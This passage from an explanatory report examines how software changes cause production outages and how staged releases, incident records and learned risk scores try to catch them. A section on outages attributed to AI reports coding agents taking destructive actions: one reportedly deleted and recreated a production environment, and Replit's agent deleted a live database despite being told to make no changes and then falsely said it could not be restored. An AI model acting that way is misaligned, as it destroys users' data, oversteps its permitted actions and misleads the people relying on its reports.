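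A company can only limit how many people receive a wrong message, or correct it afterwards. If an agent's change would send faulty invoices to 400,000 customers, releasing it to 5% of them still sends 20,000. Payments to the wrong account are similar, but correcting them may require the recipient's cooperation. Companies have to write the code for such corrections before they need it. Mobile apps present a related problem, because a company can't remove a faulty version from phones that have installed it.

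Many irreversible changes are easy to recognise from the text of the edit or from a dry run. A command that drops a table has a standard form, and a company knows which functions send email or move money. These changes need checks before they run, no matter how good the company's rollback system is.

### Failures that come too late or too rarely

A program with a memory leak holds on to memory it no longer needs. If a change leaks 20 megabytes an hour on servers with 2,000 megabytes to spare, each server will fail after 100 hours. On Vercel's schedule, the new version reaches everyone after 24 hours, so the first failures would come about three days after the release has finished. On Amazon's slower schedule, the first server would fail during the release.

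Frequent releases can hide the leak, because each one restarts the program and frees the memory. The leak may not cause an outage until a holiday, when nobody deploys anything. During a staged release, comparing memory growth on the updated and old servers could detect the leak before it causes a failure. After six hours, the updated servers would use 120 megabytes more than the old ones.

Some slow failures do not show up in any such measurement. Paddo recounts that Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about Claude Code to three changes, one of which had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic has since promised longer trial periods and gradual releases, but a six-hour stage cannot reveal a problem that appears only in complaints weeks later.

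Rare failures can also escape a staged release by chance. Consider a service with a million requests a day and a fault that affects one request in 100,000. A stage with 5% of the traffic for six hours handles 12,500 requests, so the chance of seeing even one failure is:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^12,500 ≈ 12%

After the full release, the same fault affects about ten requests every day. Longer release stages raise the chance of seeing it, but they also delay every harmless change.

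Faults that depend on load are harder still to detect, because they don't occur at random. If the agent adds one database query for each invoice, a release to 5% of traffic sends the shared database only 5% of the extra queries, and the updated servers look healthy. The database may run out of connections only at 100% of traffic, and perhaps only at the end of the month. A company can look for this fault before release by replaying last month's busiest hour against a copy of the system, but only if someone has thought of month-end load as a danger.

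Staged releases have missed failures caused by rare combinations of conditions. Microsoft's Azure Front Door, which routes web traffic, was down for eight and a half hours in October 2025, even though it had a staged release and a saved configuration known to work. According to paddo, valid customer settings passed through two versions of its control system and triggered a dormant bug, and no test had covered both versions together.

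## What production incidents show about their causes

Tests, dry runs and staged releases stop many faulty changes, so the incidents that happen in production involve faults that got past all of them. Incidents are also the most direct evidence of harm, because a failing test doesn't show how much the fault would have affected customers. To learn from an incident, a company has to record it, trace it to a change if there was one, and work out what the change contributed.

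### How companies record incidents

*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) divides the handling of an incident into detection, triage, diagnosis and mitigation. Monitoring software or customers detect a problem, engineers judge how serious it is and assign it to a team, and that team looks for the cause and restores the service. Many companies then write a postmortem, which Google's *Postmortem Culture* defines as a written record of the incident, its impact, the response, the root causes and the follow-up work to prevent a repeat.

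The link from an incident to a change can depend on a single field. *FIXME* (2021) describes typical records at a cloud operator. An incident record contains the severity, the affected components, the start and end of the outage and, if a change caused it, the ID of that change. A separate record for each change contains its purpose, its dates, a plan for undoing it and a closing code such as "successful", "failed" or "induced issues". If an engineer closes a change as successful in July and it causes an outage in November, somebody has to correct the record. A model trained on incident records will also learn from mistakes in these links.

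Public incident records often don't link an incident to the change that caused it. In *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution*, Pope and Sillito (2026) followed the links in 477 public incident reports from Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, to 1,495 code changes. Engineers made those changes after the incidents to prevent new ones, so the links don't identify the changes that caused them. Of the 1,362 proposed follow-up actions, 30% had no link to a task or code review. The follow-up changes were concentrated in a repository of server configuration, but this is weak evidence about where the original faults lay, because engineers can respond to a bug in one program by adding a limit somewhere else.

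### Triggers and underlying defects

The trigger of an incident is the event that sets it off. The underlying defect, which engineers often call the root cause, is the weakness that lets the event do damage. O'Reilly's *Example Postmortem*, a sample document from Google engineers, illustrates the difference with an invented search engine for Shakespeare's works. Scholars discover a new sonnet, and users rush to search for a word in it that appears nowhere else in Shakespeare. Each failed search leaks a little of some resource. Few searches fail in normal traffic, so nobody notices the leak, but the rush takes the search engine down for 66 minutes. The trigger is the rush of searches, and the defect is the leak, which could have been introduced years earlier.

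A change can therefore introduce a defect, trigger one that already exists, or do both. Renaming the billing field `cust` does both if a service requires the old name. By contrast, an agent that adds a link to the Shakespeare search page from a popular website would only trigger an existing defect, because its edit would contain no error. Predicting the resulting outage would require knowing about the leak in the search service. This makes triggers harder to predict than new defects, because the text of an edit can reveal only defects in the new code.

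### How often a change is the trigger

The best-known figures come from Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which classifies the triggers of outages between 2010 and 2017 from a sample of thousands of postmortems:

| Trigger | Share of outages |
|---|---|
| new version of a program | 37% |
| new configuration | 31% |
| change in user behaviour | 9% |
| data-processing pipeline | 6% |
| change at a service provider | 5% |
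| gradual loss of performance | 5% |
| capacity management | 5% |
| hardware | 2% |

Program and configuration releases together triggered 68% of the outages. Google lists only the eight most common triggers, yet their shares add up to 100%, so it probably left outages with rarer triggers out of the total. If so, releases triggered somewhat less than 68% of all outages.

Configuration accounts for nearly half of the outages triggered by releases, but call graphs usually don't include it. Google has no separate category for data changes. The closest one, the pipeline category, could include failures unrelated to data changes.

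In Google's separate list of root causes, software faults account for 41%, failures in the development process for 20%, "complex system behaviors" for 17%, poor deployment planning for 7%, and network failures for 3%. A method that analyzes edits would probably do worst on the complex system behaviors, which may involve no single faulty line.

The 68% is the share of outages that changes triggered, so it doesn't measure how often a change triggers an outage. If a company made a million changes in a period and those changes triggered 680 of its 1,000 outages, only about one change in 1,500 would have triggered an outage.

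More recently, *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) also reports that configuration errors cause most cloud failures, ahead of overload and network problems. However, its categories mix triggers with defects. Increased load is usually a trigger and a code bug is a defect, so an outage like the Shakespeare search engine's could fit either category. The analysis also leaves out AWS, the largest cloud provider, because AWS gave a cause for only 2.1% of its events.

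*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports how engineers ended incidents in services at Microsoft. They rolled back a program in 8.9% of cases and a configuration change in 6.3%, about 15% in total. Changes may well have triggered more incidents, since engineers can't always roll back a change and sometimes find a quicker remedy. In another 5.4% of cases, they raised a configured limit such as a timeout, as the HBase developers did.

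Public reports are also a selective sample. Tran and colleagues collected 950 reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian, including 429 from Atlassian. They discarded many reports that said only that the problem was over, and excluded AWS because it had published just 17. A fault that affects several services can produce several reports, so counting reports would overstate how common faults are in widely used components.

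One of the reports describes a typical incident triggered by a change. In April 2022, Google engineers altered a setting to improve performance, and Gmail delayed or rejected messages around the world. The engineers reversed the change, and service was back to normal within 65 minutes. Google then promised to release such changes in stages instead of everywhere at once. Other incidents are not caused by changes. According to Google Cloud (2026), an outage in one of its regions in October 2026 began when a data centre lost its external electricity supply.

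Google's figure of two-thirds is therefore the most useful estimate of the share of outages that changes trigger, but it describes one company's systems almost a decade ago. It also doesn't show whether anyone could have predicted those outages. Finding that out requires examining individual cases.

### AWS, October 2025

DynamoDB is an AWS database service on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find it by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's address directory. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the automated system that keeps these DNS entries up to date. A program called the Planner regularly produces a new plan of addresses, and three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. On the night of October 19, 2025, they interfered with each other:

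1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them to every entry.
3. The first Enactor, whose check was now out of date, replaced DynamoDB's main entry for the region with its old plan.
4. The second Enactor, which was clearing away old plans, deleted this one and left the entry without any addresses.

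The automation could not recover from this state, so engineers had to repair it by hand. The defect was a race condition, a fault that appears only when processes act in a particular order. Timing triggered it, and AWS mentions no new code or configuration that night, so a gate would have had no change to block.

A dependency graph could have listed the services that relied on DynamoDB, including the system that manages the physical servers behind EC2, which rents out virtual machines. But it couldn't have predicted the failure, because the dependencies were the same on nights when nothing failed. It also couldn't have predicted how long the damage would last. DynamoDB recovered in just under three hours. By then, the server manager had so many expired leases to renew that the renewals timed out before finishing. EC2 did not fully recover until 1:50 the following afternoon.

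Two smaller failures are more like the gaps in static analysis. Redshift, a data warehouse service, rejected some users' queries in every region because it was checking their group membership through a system in Northern Virginia. A graph that recorded the region each call goes to would have contained this link. AWS's support site could bypass its account-data system if that system failed to respond, but the system returned invalid data instead, and the site shut out legitimate customers. The engineers knew about this dependency but had not prepared for it to fail in this way.

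### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare's network passes traffic between websites and their visitors. On November 18, 2025, its engineers changed the permissions on a database so that users could see details of more tables (Cloudflare, 2025). One program used a query that listed a table's columns without specifying the database. After the change, the query found the same table in two places and returned duplicates.

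Every five minutes, the query's results went into a file for a machine learning model that detects automated visitors. The file normally described about 60 inputs to the model, and the software that read it had room for 200. The duplicates pushed the file over that limit and the software crashed. For about three hours, visitors saw error pages instead of websites.

The permission change triggered the crash only because the query was incomplete and the software could not handle an oversized file. A call graph contains none of the links from the permissions to the query, the file and the crash. A graph that included them would also have flagged every other program that looked up the same kind of table details, and it still would not have counted the rows. Running the query once with the new permissions and comparing the result with the limit would have exposed the problem.

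Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of its software at the time, so two versions read the same file. The new version crashed, while the old one kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero. That score would have led customers with rules against automated traffic to block many real people. The same dependency led to different outcomes, as it did for the services that read `cust`.

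Cloudflare's engineers were introducing the permission change gradually. At first, the query sometimes ran on an updated part of the database and sometimes on an old one, so the network repeatedly failed and recovered, and the engineers suspected an attack. The staged release limited how much of the database had changed, but each new file the query produced went quickly to the entire network. Cloudflare would have had to release the file in stages as well to limit the damage.

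### Google Cloud, June 2025

The defect that caused Google Cloud's outage of June 12, 2025 had been in production for about two weeks before it was triggered. Google had added code to Service Control, which checks requests against quotas and other policies, and released it region by region. Willison (2025) quotes Google's explanation that the faulty part never ran during the release because only a certain kind of policy change could activate it. On June 12, a policy with unintended blank fields entered the database and spread around the world within seconds. The new code could not handle blank fields, so Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region.

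A graph that linked Service Control to the policy table would have produced the same warning for every harmless policy. Much simpler checks would have been more useful. A schema that prohibited blank fields would have rejected the policy, and a reviewer or a language model might have found the missing check in the code without information about the rest of the system.

Google also said that a feature flag, a switch that turns on new code for a few users at a time, would have exposed the fault in staging. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) questions this, because the fault had gone unnoticed in production for two weeks. The flag would have helped only if someone had also tried a policy that made the faulty code run.

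### Microsoft, November 2026

The delay was much longer at Microsoft. Just after 8 p.m. in New York on November 11, 2026, an automated system moved traffic from Teams, the company's chat and video service, to a group of servers that also handled Outlook email. According to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026), an unrelated problem had already put nearly 14% of that group's capacity out of service. The extra load triggered a defect from an update in July. Processes on a server blocked each other while waiting for the same resource, and the server ran out of memory and processing power. Its traffic then moved to the next server, which failed the same way, until more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

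Microsoft had tested the July update under heavy load, but on machines with fewer processor cores, because it usually tests on the weakest hardware to see whether an update will overload it. This defect was worse on machines with more cores. The update then ran worldwide for over three months without trouble, so even a month of canary testing might not have caught it.

The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026) reports that Microsoft took about 15 hours to recognise the scale of the problem and another 15 to begin deploying a fix. Rolling back recent updates had no effect because the defect was older than all of them, so engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier behaviour. The case for relying on rollback depends on a short delay between failure and fix, but here it took more than a day to begin deploying one.

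In July, a dependency graph could have shown that Outlook depended on these servers. It could have shown the same for Teams if it included the backup routes that traffic takes when its usual servers are unavailable. But the same dependencies existed for every harmless update to the servers, so predicting the failure would have required a load test on newer machines, probably with some of the capacity switched off.

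In all four outages, a sufficiently complete graph could have identified many of the services at risk, but not the conditions that made them fail. Famous outages are a biased sample of what can go wrong, though, and they probably understate how much a graph helps earlier on. Tests or the first canaries usually catch an ordinary break, such as a missing field, so it rarely leads to an outage that makes the news.

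### Outages attributed to AI

The Microsoft outage was one of several that month. JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency also had technical failures, and conspiracy theories spread on social media. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that officials and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. Microsoft said its own outage did not stem from AI. There may be an indirect connection, since AI tools are finding more security flaws and organisations' rush to patch them can cause failures.

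Better evidence about coding agents comes from cases where someone identified what the agent did. The most disputed case involved Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, in December 2025. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro change a system that AWS customers used. According to the Reuters summary in The Standard, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Financial Times, which cited people familiar with the matter, also reported a second outage involving Amazon's AI tools.

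Amazon rejected this account. It described the cause as "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and said the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or with manual work. Amazon said the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions. It also said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption, and it called the report of a second outage "entirely false". Even so, it introduced new safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

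Much of this dispute is about which cause to name. In its statement, Amazon denied that AI was the cause but did not deny that Kiro had carried out the deletion. If the press account is right about the deletion, the agent's action was the trigger, and the excessive permissions were the underlying defect. The two sides still disagree about how serious the interruption was and whether there was a second one, and outsiders can't settle either question.

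A database deletion involving Replit's coding agent is less disputed. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an application with the agent and had told it to make no further changes. He reported that it deleted his live database anyway and then wrongly told him he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. Replit then began automatically separating development databases from live ones and announced work on a mode in which the agent can plan and discuss changes without making them.

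Requiring approval for destructive commands could have prevented both deletions. Amazon and Replit responded by limiting what an agent can do on its own, rather than trying to forecast its mistakes. These limits also protect against errors unlike any used to build a predictor.

These cases may be a poor guide to what agents usually break. A deletion during a session is dramatic and easy to blame on the agent. But if an agent's change passes its tests, is released normally and causes a failure in another team's service two months later, engineers may record it as an ordinary software fault. The fields *FIXME* lists for a change include its purpose, dates and team, but not whether an agent wrote it. Such failures could therefore be much more common than the public record suggests, or they could be rare.

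### Surveys of AI code and outages

Some companies have tried to fill this gap by surveying engineers and managers. Harness, which sells software delivery tools, reported in *The State of AI in Software Engineering* (2025) that 72% of the organisations it surveyed had had at least one production incident caused by AI-generated code. In another 2025 survey, by Aikido Security, which sells tools for finding security flaws, about one in five organisations reported a serious incident linked to such code. Both companies sell products for the problem they asked about. The difference between their figures also suggests that the results depend heavily on who answers and what counts as an incident.

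These answers are opinions about causes, and even accurate ones would not give the chance that an AI-written change leads to an incident. Suppose one company merges 10,000 such changes a year and one in 5,000 causes an incident. Its chance of having at least one incident that year is:

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^10,000 ≈ 86%

A second company merges only 1,000 changes, but one in 500 causes an incident, so its chance of having at least one incident is also about 86%. Both companies would probably answer yes, although the second company's changes are ten times as likely to cause an incident. The share of companies that answer yes would also rise as agents write more code, even if each change became safer.

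The answers also don't provide a comparison with human programmers, who caused many outages long before coding agents existed. To estimate the difference, a company would have to record who or what wrote each change, count the incidents it could trace to each group, and compare changes of similar size and purpose.

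## Risk scores learned from past incidents

A company that has traced its past incidents to the changes that caused them can use those records to give each new change a risk score, a number that ranks changes by their estimated chance of causing a defect or an incident. The score comes from a statistical model of how past changes that did harm differed from those that did not in their size, their authors and the history of the files they edited.

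Unlike impact analysis, a risk score doesn't require a map of the system. A change that causes damage through a hidden dependency can get a high score if similar changes have caused trouble before. But the score doesn't identify what will break. If an agent renames the billing field `cust`, an engineer won't know from a high score alone to test the shipping service.

### Just-in-time defect prediction

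Early research on defect prediction tried to identify the files or packages most likely to contain defects. Kamei, Shihab and colleagues point out in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* (2013) that such a prediction may come a year after the faulty edit, when its author has forgotten the reasons for it. It can also be hard to find the right person to ask, since up to 155 developers had worked on some Mozilla files. Just-in-time defect prediction instead scores each change when a developer submits it.

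The idea goes back to 2000, when Mockus and Weiss studied the software for a large telephone switch. They estimated the chance that a requested modification, which could consist of many separate edits, would introduce a fault. The risk rose with the number of subsystems the modification touched and fell with the programmer's experience. Kim and colleagues later scored individual changes in open-source projects, using the words in the edited code and in the developers' descriptions.

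Kamei and colleagues, who included Mockus, extended the method to more than 250,000 changes from six open-source and five commercial projects. They used 14 features, which later studies adopted as the standard set:

| Group | Features of a change |
|---|---|
| Spread | number of subsystems, directories and files edited; how evenly the edits are distributed across the files |
| Size | lines added; lines deleted; length of the files before the change |
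| Purpose | whether the change fixes a defect |
| History | number of developers who have edited the files; average time since the last edit; number of different changes that last edited them |
| Experience | author's past changes; the same count with more weight on recent ones; author's past changes to the same subsystems |

Most of these measures are simple counts. Entropy, −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, measures how evenly the edits are spread across files, where pₖ is the share of edited lines in file k. If a change edits 30, 20 and 10 lines in three files, the entropy is 1.46. Dividing by the maximum for three files, log₂ 3, gives 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. A change that edits 58, 1 and 1 lines gets 0.15. Recent experience is a weighted count of a developer's changes, in which changes from the current year count fully, those from the year before count half and those from the year before that count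 a third.

Fixing a defect counts as a warning sign because, as Kamei and colleagues explain, files with past defects tend to have more in future. In the open-source projects they studied, fixes were more likely than other changes to introduce a defect.

### The logistic model

Logistic regression combines the features into a probability, p:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The x values are the features, and fitting the model to past changes determines the weights, b. Suppose a model has only two features and the following invented weights:

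z = −7 + 0.5 × log₂(files edited) + 1 × (1 if the files have caused an incident before, otherwise 0)

A change to one file that has never caused an incident has z = −7 and a probability of about 0.09%. A change to eight files, at least one of which has caused an incident, has z = −7 + 1.5 + 1 = −4.5 and a probability of 1.1%. The second change is 12 times as risky as the first, but it will almost certainly do no harm. An engineer can also see from the weights how much each feature contributed to the score, which is harder with most other kinds of model.

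Across all the projects they studied, Kamei and colleagues' models found 64% of the changes that introduced defects, with a precision of 34%. The models labelled 68% of all changes correctly, but accuracy is a poor measure here. About 20% of changes in the open-source projects introduced a defect, so a rule that called every change clean would have been right about 80% of the time without finding any defects. Kamei and colleagues report that an average open-source project had 9.4 changes a day, of which 1.9 introduced a defect. The model would flag 3.4 changes a day, including 1.3 of the faulty ones, so developers would check about two harmless changes a day.

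The ranking did worse than random selection when reviewers had little time. Kamei and colleagues assumed that reviewers could read only 20% of all modified lines and would start with the highest-scoring changes. These reviewers would find 5% of the faulty changes in the open-source projects and 8% in the commercial ones, compared with 20% if they picked changes at random. Large changes tend to get high scores, so a few of them use up the line limit. Ranking changes by predicted defects per modified line raised the figures to 28% and 43%. A company that sends its riskiest changes to human reviewers therefore has to decide whether to limit the number of changes or the number of lines they read.

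### Tracing fixes back to faults

A model can learn from past changes only if someone has labelled each one as harmful or harmless. Few companies have such records, so most studies use the SZZ algorithm, which takes its name from Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. It works backwards from repairs:

1. Search the descriptions of past changes for words such as "fixed" or "bug" and for the numbers of bug reports.
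2. Check in the bug tracker that each of these changes really fixed a defect.
3. List the lines that the fix altered, find the change that had last edited each of those lines, and label it as the one that introduced the defect.

Suppose an agent edits a line of the billing service's tax calculation in May, and a developer corrects the same line in June with the description "Fixed bug 12345". SZZ will label the May change as faulty, which is correct in this case.

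In other cases, SZZ traces the fault to the wrong change or to none. If someone had reformatted the line between May and June, basic SZZ would trace the fault to the reformatting. A fix that only adds lines leaves nothing to trace. This would be a problem for faults like the one behind Google Cloud's June 2025 outage, where the code lacked a check for blank fields. Some projects also don't mention bug numbers in their change descriptions. For two of these, Kamei and colleagues had to skip the second step and treat every change whose description contained a word like "fixed" as a repair.

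SZZ is least reliable when a change breaks something in another file. *KG-Commit* (Hesamolhokama, Beyrami Aghbash et al., 2026) describes a change that moves `Config.java` to a different package without editing its contents. `ApiServer.java` still refers to the old location, so the program no longer compiles. A developer would probably fix this by correcting the reference in `ApiServer.java`. SZZ would then trace the bug to the commit that added the reference, even though the reference was correct when it was written, and label the move as harmless.

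The same thing would happen with a silent break. If renaming `cust` breaks the shipping service and the shipping team updates its own code, the repair is in a different repository, so SZZ does not label the billing change as faulty. The labels are therefore likely to be wrong for the changes whose faults a coding agent's own tests are least able to catch.

Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* that this kind of tracing may have extremely low accuracy. They also note that what a project records as a "bug" can account for more than 75% of its changes, few of which concern a problem that any customer noticed. A model trained on these labels predicts future repairs rather than production incidents.

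Wrong labels distort both training and testing. In training, the model learns to associate risk with harmless changes. In testing, a model that correctly flags the renamed field is scored as raising a false alarm, while one that flags the harmless line in the shipping service is scored as correct. Because the same algorithm labels both sets of data, a model can even score well by learning the algorithm's biases, such as a tendency to label changes as risky when they are in files that developers repair often.

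Late labels cause a similar problem, because every faulty change looks harmless until somebody discovers the fault. A model trained in September 2026, for instance, would have learned from Microsoft's July update as an example of a safe change. A company could leave out the most recent months until their labels settle, but the model would then miss recent trends. Hesamolhokama and colleagues cite McIntosh and Kamei, who found that the properties of faulty changes shift over time.

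Many studies avoid this difficulty by the way they divide their data. Kamei and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the changes into ten parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the other nine. The model can then learn from changes made after the ones it is predicting, with labels that nobody would have had at the time. Training on earlier changes and testing on later ones is closer to real use. KG-Commit combines features of each change with a graph of the project and its history. In a time-ordered test on 11 Apache projects, it had the best average results of seven methods, and it would rank a randomly chosen faulty change above a randomly chosen clean one about 81% of the time.

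### How Meta built its score

Meta has better labels than most researchers. Its engineers investigate every production incident and record what triggered it, so Mockus and colleagues could link incidents to changes without tracing repairs. But if a surge in traffic exposes an old fault, as in the Shakespeare example, engineers may record the surge as the trigger, and the change that introduced the fault will still be labeled as not having caused an incident.

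Before Meta had a statistical model, it asked experts to list the most important parts of the code and restricted changes to those parts at sensitive times, such as holidays. Mockus and colleagues replayed this rule on past data and found that it would have held back 27.3% of all changes, including 38% of those that caused incidents. With the same number of changes held back, a logistic model that scored files would have caught 56% of the incident-causing changes, and one that scored whole changes would have caught 60.8%.

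The researchers began with about 20 candidate features and eventually considered almost 100, but the best models needed only about 15. The most important features for scoring changes were earlier incidents in the same files, the number of reviewers and the number of files. One of the more unusual features measures how central the edited files are in the call graph, counting a link to an important file for more than a link to an obscure one. A risk model can therefore include a measure of a change's reach.

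The features are signs of risk and not necessarily causes of it. For example, Mockus and colleagues expect code with a history of incidents to have more tests than other code, because engineers add tests after an incident. A model could then associate thorough testing with higher risk, even though removing the tests would make incidents more likely.

### The 2024 test of language models

A logistic model based on such features may give a high score to an edit that only adds a comment, because an earlier change to the same file caused an incident. It can also miss a dangerous pattern in the code. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models that read the edit could do better.

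The researchers used changes from one part of Meta and split them by date. They trained the models on 855,282 changes that closed between January 2022 and early May 2023, and tested them on 181,052 changes from July to the start of October 2023. Of the test changes, 305 (0.17%) had caused an incident. Because incidents were rare, the researchers removed harmless changes from the training data until there were five for each harmful one. They left the test data unchanged.

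The language models received each change's title, the author's test plan and the edited code, but not the information about authors and past incidents that the logistic model used. The researchers tried two ways of getting a score from the larger models. One was to train a small separate classifier on the model's internal representation of each change. The other was to fine-tune the model itself by continuing its training on past changes, each followed by a 1 if it had caused an incident and a 0 if not. The score for a new change was then the probability the model gave to 1 as the next symbol.

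The table gives the share of incidents that each model would have captured if Meta had held the riskiest 5%, 10% or 50% of changes:

| Model | 5% held | 10% held | 50% held |
|---|---|---|---|
| logistic regression, then in use at Meta | 18.7% | 27.9% | 84.6% |
| StarBERT, an older type of language model | 11.5% | 23.6% | 68.9% |
| iCodeLlama, 34 billion parameters, separate classifier | 10.8% | 18.0% | 69.2% |
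| iCodeLlama, fine-tuned | 23.6% | 35.7% | 83.0% |
| iDiffLlama, 13 billion parameters, separate classifier | 12.1% | 22.6% | 75.7% |
| iDiffLlama, fine-tuned | 26.2% | 42.3% | 88.5% |

Holding 5%, 10% or 50% of changes at random would capture, on average, the same percentage of incidents. At these three levels, the fine-tuned iDiffLlama captured 1.40, 1.52 and 1.05 times as many incidents as logistic regression. Its lead was clearest when Meta held 10% of changes, where it captured about 129 of the 305 incidents and logistic regression captured about 85. When Meta held half of all changes, the difference was only about 12 incidents, which could be due to chance. About 35 incidents came from the half that iDiffLlama ranked as safer.

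Both large models, which read the code itself, did worse than a logistic regression on a dozen simple features until the researchers fine-tuned them on past incidents. Earlier training on past code changes also seems to have helped, since iDiffLlama had it and beat a model more than twice its size that had learned mostly from finished code.

The result also held in a second part of Meta, whose code did not overlap with the first's. Of 160 incidents there, iDiffLlama captured 21.9%, 39.4% and 88.8% at the three levels, compared with 11.9%, 26.3% and 84.4% for that organisation's logistic model. A company with different tools and practices could still get different results.

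The raw scores can't be read as the chance of an incident, because one in six training examples was harmful, compared with about one in 600 changes in the test. Even if the model had fitted its training data perfectly, a score of 0.5 would mean a real chance of slightly under 1%. The scores can still be useful for ranking changes, and Meta uses them this way, setting its limits by a change's rank.

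The test replayed past changes, so it measures how many harmful changes Meta would have held. It can't measure how many incidents this would have prevented, because an engineer might have found nothing wrong with a held change and released it anyway. Meta also tests and reviews changes before release, so the score reflects the chance that a change causes an incident despite those checks. Some changes may have a low score only because human reviewers usually catch their faults.

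### What Meta has reported since

Meta has changed the score since 2024 but has published little new evidence of its accuracy. In August 2025, Meta described a score that uses both the text of a change and information about it, which suggests that it combines the two earlier approaches. Meta was also building separate models, then at an earlier stage, for configuration changes, which it said trigger many incidents, second to code changes.

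Adams and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that Meta tunes the score to catch as many harmful changes as possible for a given share of changes flagged. Their example, "flagging 10% of diffs while catching 60%", would be a large improvement on 42.3%, but they present it as an illustration of the aim, not a test result. By then, about 20 tools at Meta used the score, including those that approve some changes automatically.

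Two months later, *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) described a version based on Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. The paper still cites the 2024 result, in which 10% of changes accounted for just over 40% of incidents, and puts the share of changes that cause an incident at about two in a thousand.

Engineers often complain that they don't know why a change has a high score. A language model produces the score without a list of weights, so Liu and colleagues used its attention values, which indicate how strongly each part of the input influenced the model's calculation at a given step. They added up these values for each hunk, a block of neighbouring edited lines, and highlighted the two hunks with the highest totals. For a set of past incidents in which experts had marked the lines responsible, the highlighted hunks included at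 least one marked line in 53.85% of cases and made up 26.28% of the edited lines on average.

That is better than highlighting nothing, though the test set may have been small, since the percentages for individual lines are all consistent with only 26 changes. Engineers who tried the feature sent 7 positive comments and 48 negative ones, but people with complaints are more likely to send comments, so these numbers don't measure how useful the feature was overall. The complaints were that it highlighted test files, automatically generated code and routine patterns. High attention can also mean that a piece of code made the change look safer. Even a perfect highlight would identify only the dangerous part of the edit. For the renamed field, it would point to `cust` in the billing code, and the engineer would still have to find out who reads it.

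### The Prime Video study

Amazon's video service has tried to assess the risk of code changes without using information about developers or project history. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) argue that data about individual developers raise privacy concerns and that a new project has no history to learn from. They use 28 features drawn from the change and the files it edits, including the number of lines added and deleted, the complexity of the code, the type of change, and coding style violations.

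The researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to measure most of these features because it could handle Java, Kotlin and TypeScript without a separate program for each. Its values correlated at 0.73 with those from ordinary scripts, so they followed the general pattern but were often inexact. The researchers then trained several conventional models on the features. XGBoost performed best. It adds up the results of many small decision trees, so it can represent combinations of features that logistic regression misses.

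They tested the models on Prime Video's own changes and on ApacheJIT, a public dataset of changes to Apache projects:

| Method | Prime Video precision | Prime Video recall | Prime Video F1 | ApacheJIT precision | ApacheJIT recall | ApacheJIT F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.926 | 0.788 | 0.846 | 0.689 | 0.875 | 0.771 |
| random forest | 0.811 | 0.830 | 0.815 | 0.603 | 0.978 | 0.746 |
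| logistic regression | 0.116 | 0.199 | 0.145 | 0.124 | 0.218 | 0.158 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with six examples | 0.157 | 0.779 | 0.261 | 0.127 | 0.872 | 0.222 |

XGBoost had an average recall of 0.83 and an average F1 of 0.81 across the two datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model that the researchers prompted but did not fine-tune, found most of the risky changes but flagged far too many safe ones. This fits Meta's finding that a language model needs training on past incidents before it can rank changes well.

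The complexity of the code predicted risk much better than the size of the edit. On Prime Video's changes, XGBoost had an F1 of 0.809 using only the features for code structure and 0.565 using only the amount of code changed. Removing the size features from the full model made almost no difference.

The Prime Video data contained 149 risky changes and 2,831 safe ones, so 5% were risky. Engineers had linked each risky change to an incident in a formal report, and experts checked the links. Kurup and colleagues say that about 5% of the service's production changes lead to such incidents, and they sampled ApacheJIT to have the same share of risky changes. Risky changes were about 30 times as common in the Prime Video data as in Meta's test. The two companies may define incidents differently, and Prime Video's risky changes came from the 40 software packages with the most incident-related code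 reviews.

### Why a high F1 may not carry over

Precision, and therefore F1, falls as risky changes become rarer, even if a model is exactly as good at telling them apart from safe ones. XGBoost's results imply that it flagged about 0.33% of the safe changes at Prime Video and 2.1% of those in ApacheJIT. If these rates and its recall stayed the same, its scores would vary as follows:

| Share of changes that are risky | Prime Video precision | Prime Video F1 | ApacheJIT precision | ApacheJIT F1 |
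|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced data) | 0.996 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 5% (the study's data) | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 0.17% (Meta's test) | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

At Meta's incident rate, 93% of the warnings from the ApacheJIT model would be false alarms. This problem barely shows up in studies that test on equal numbers of risky and safe changes.

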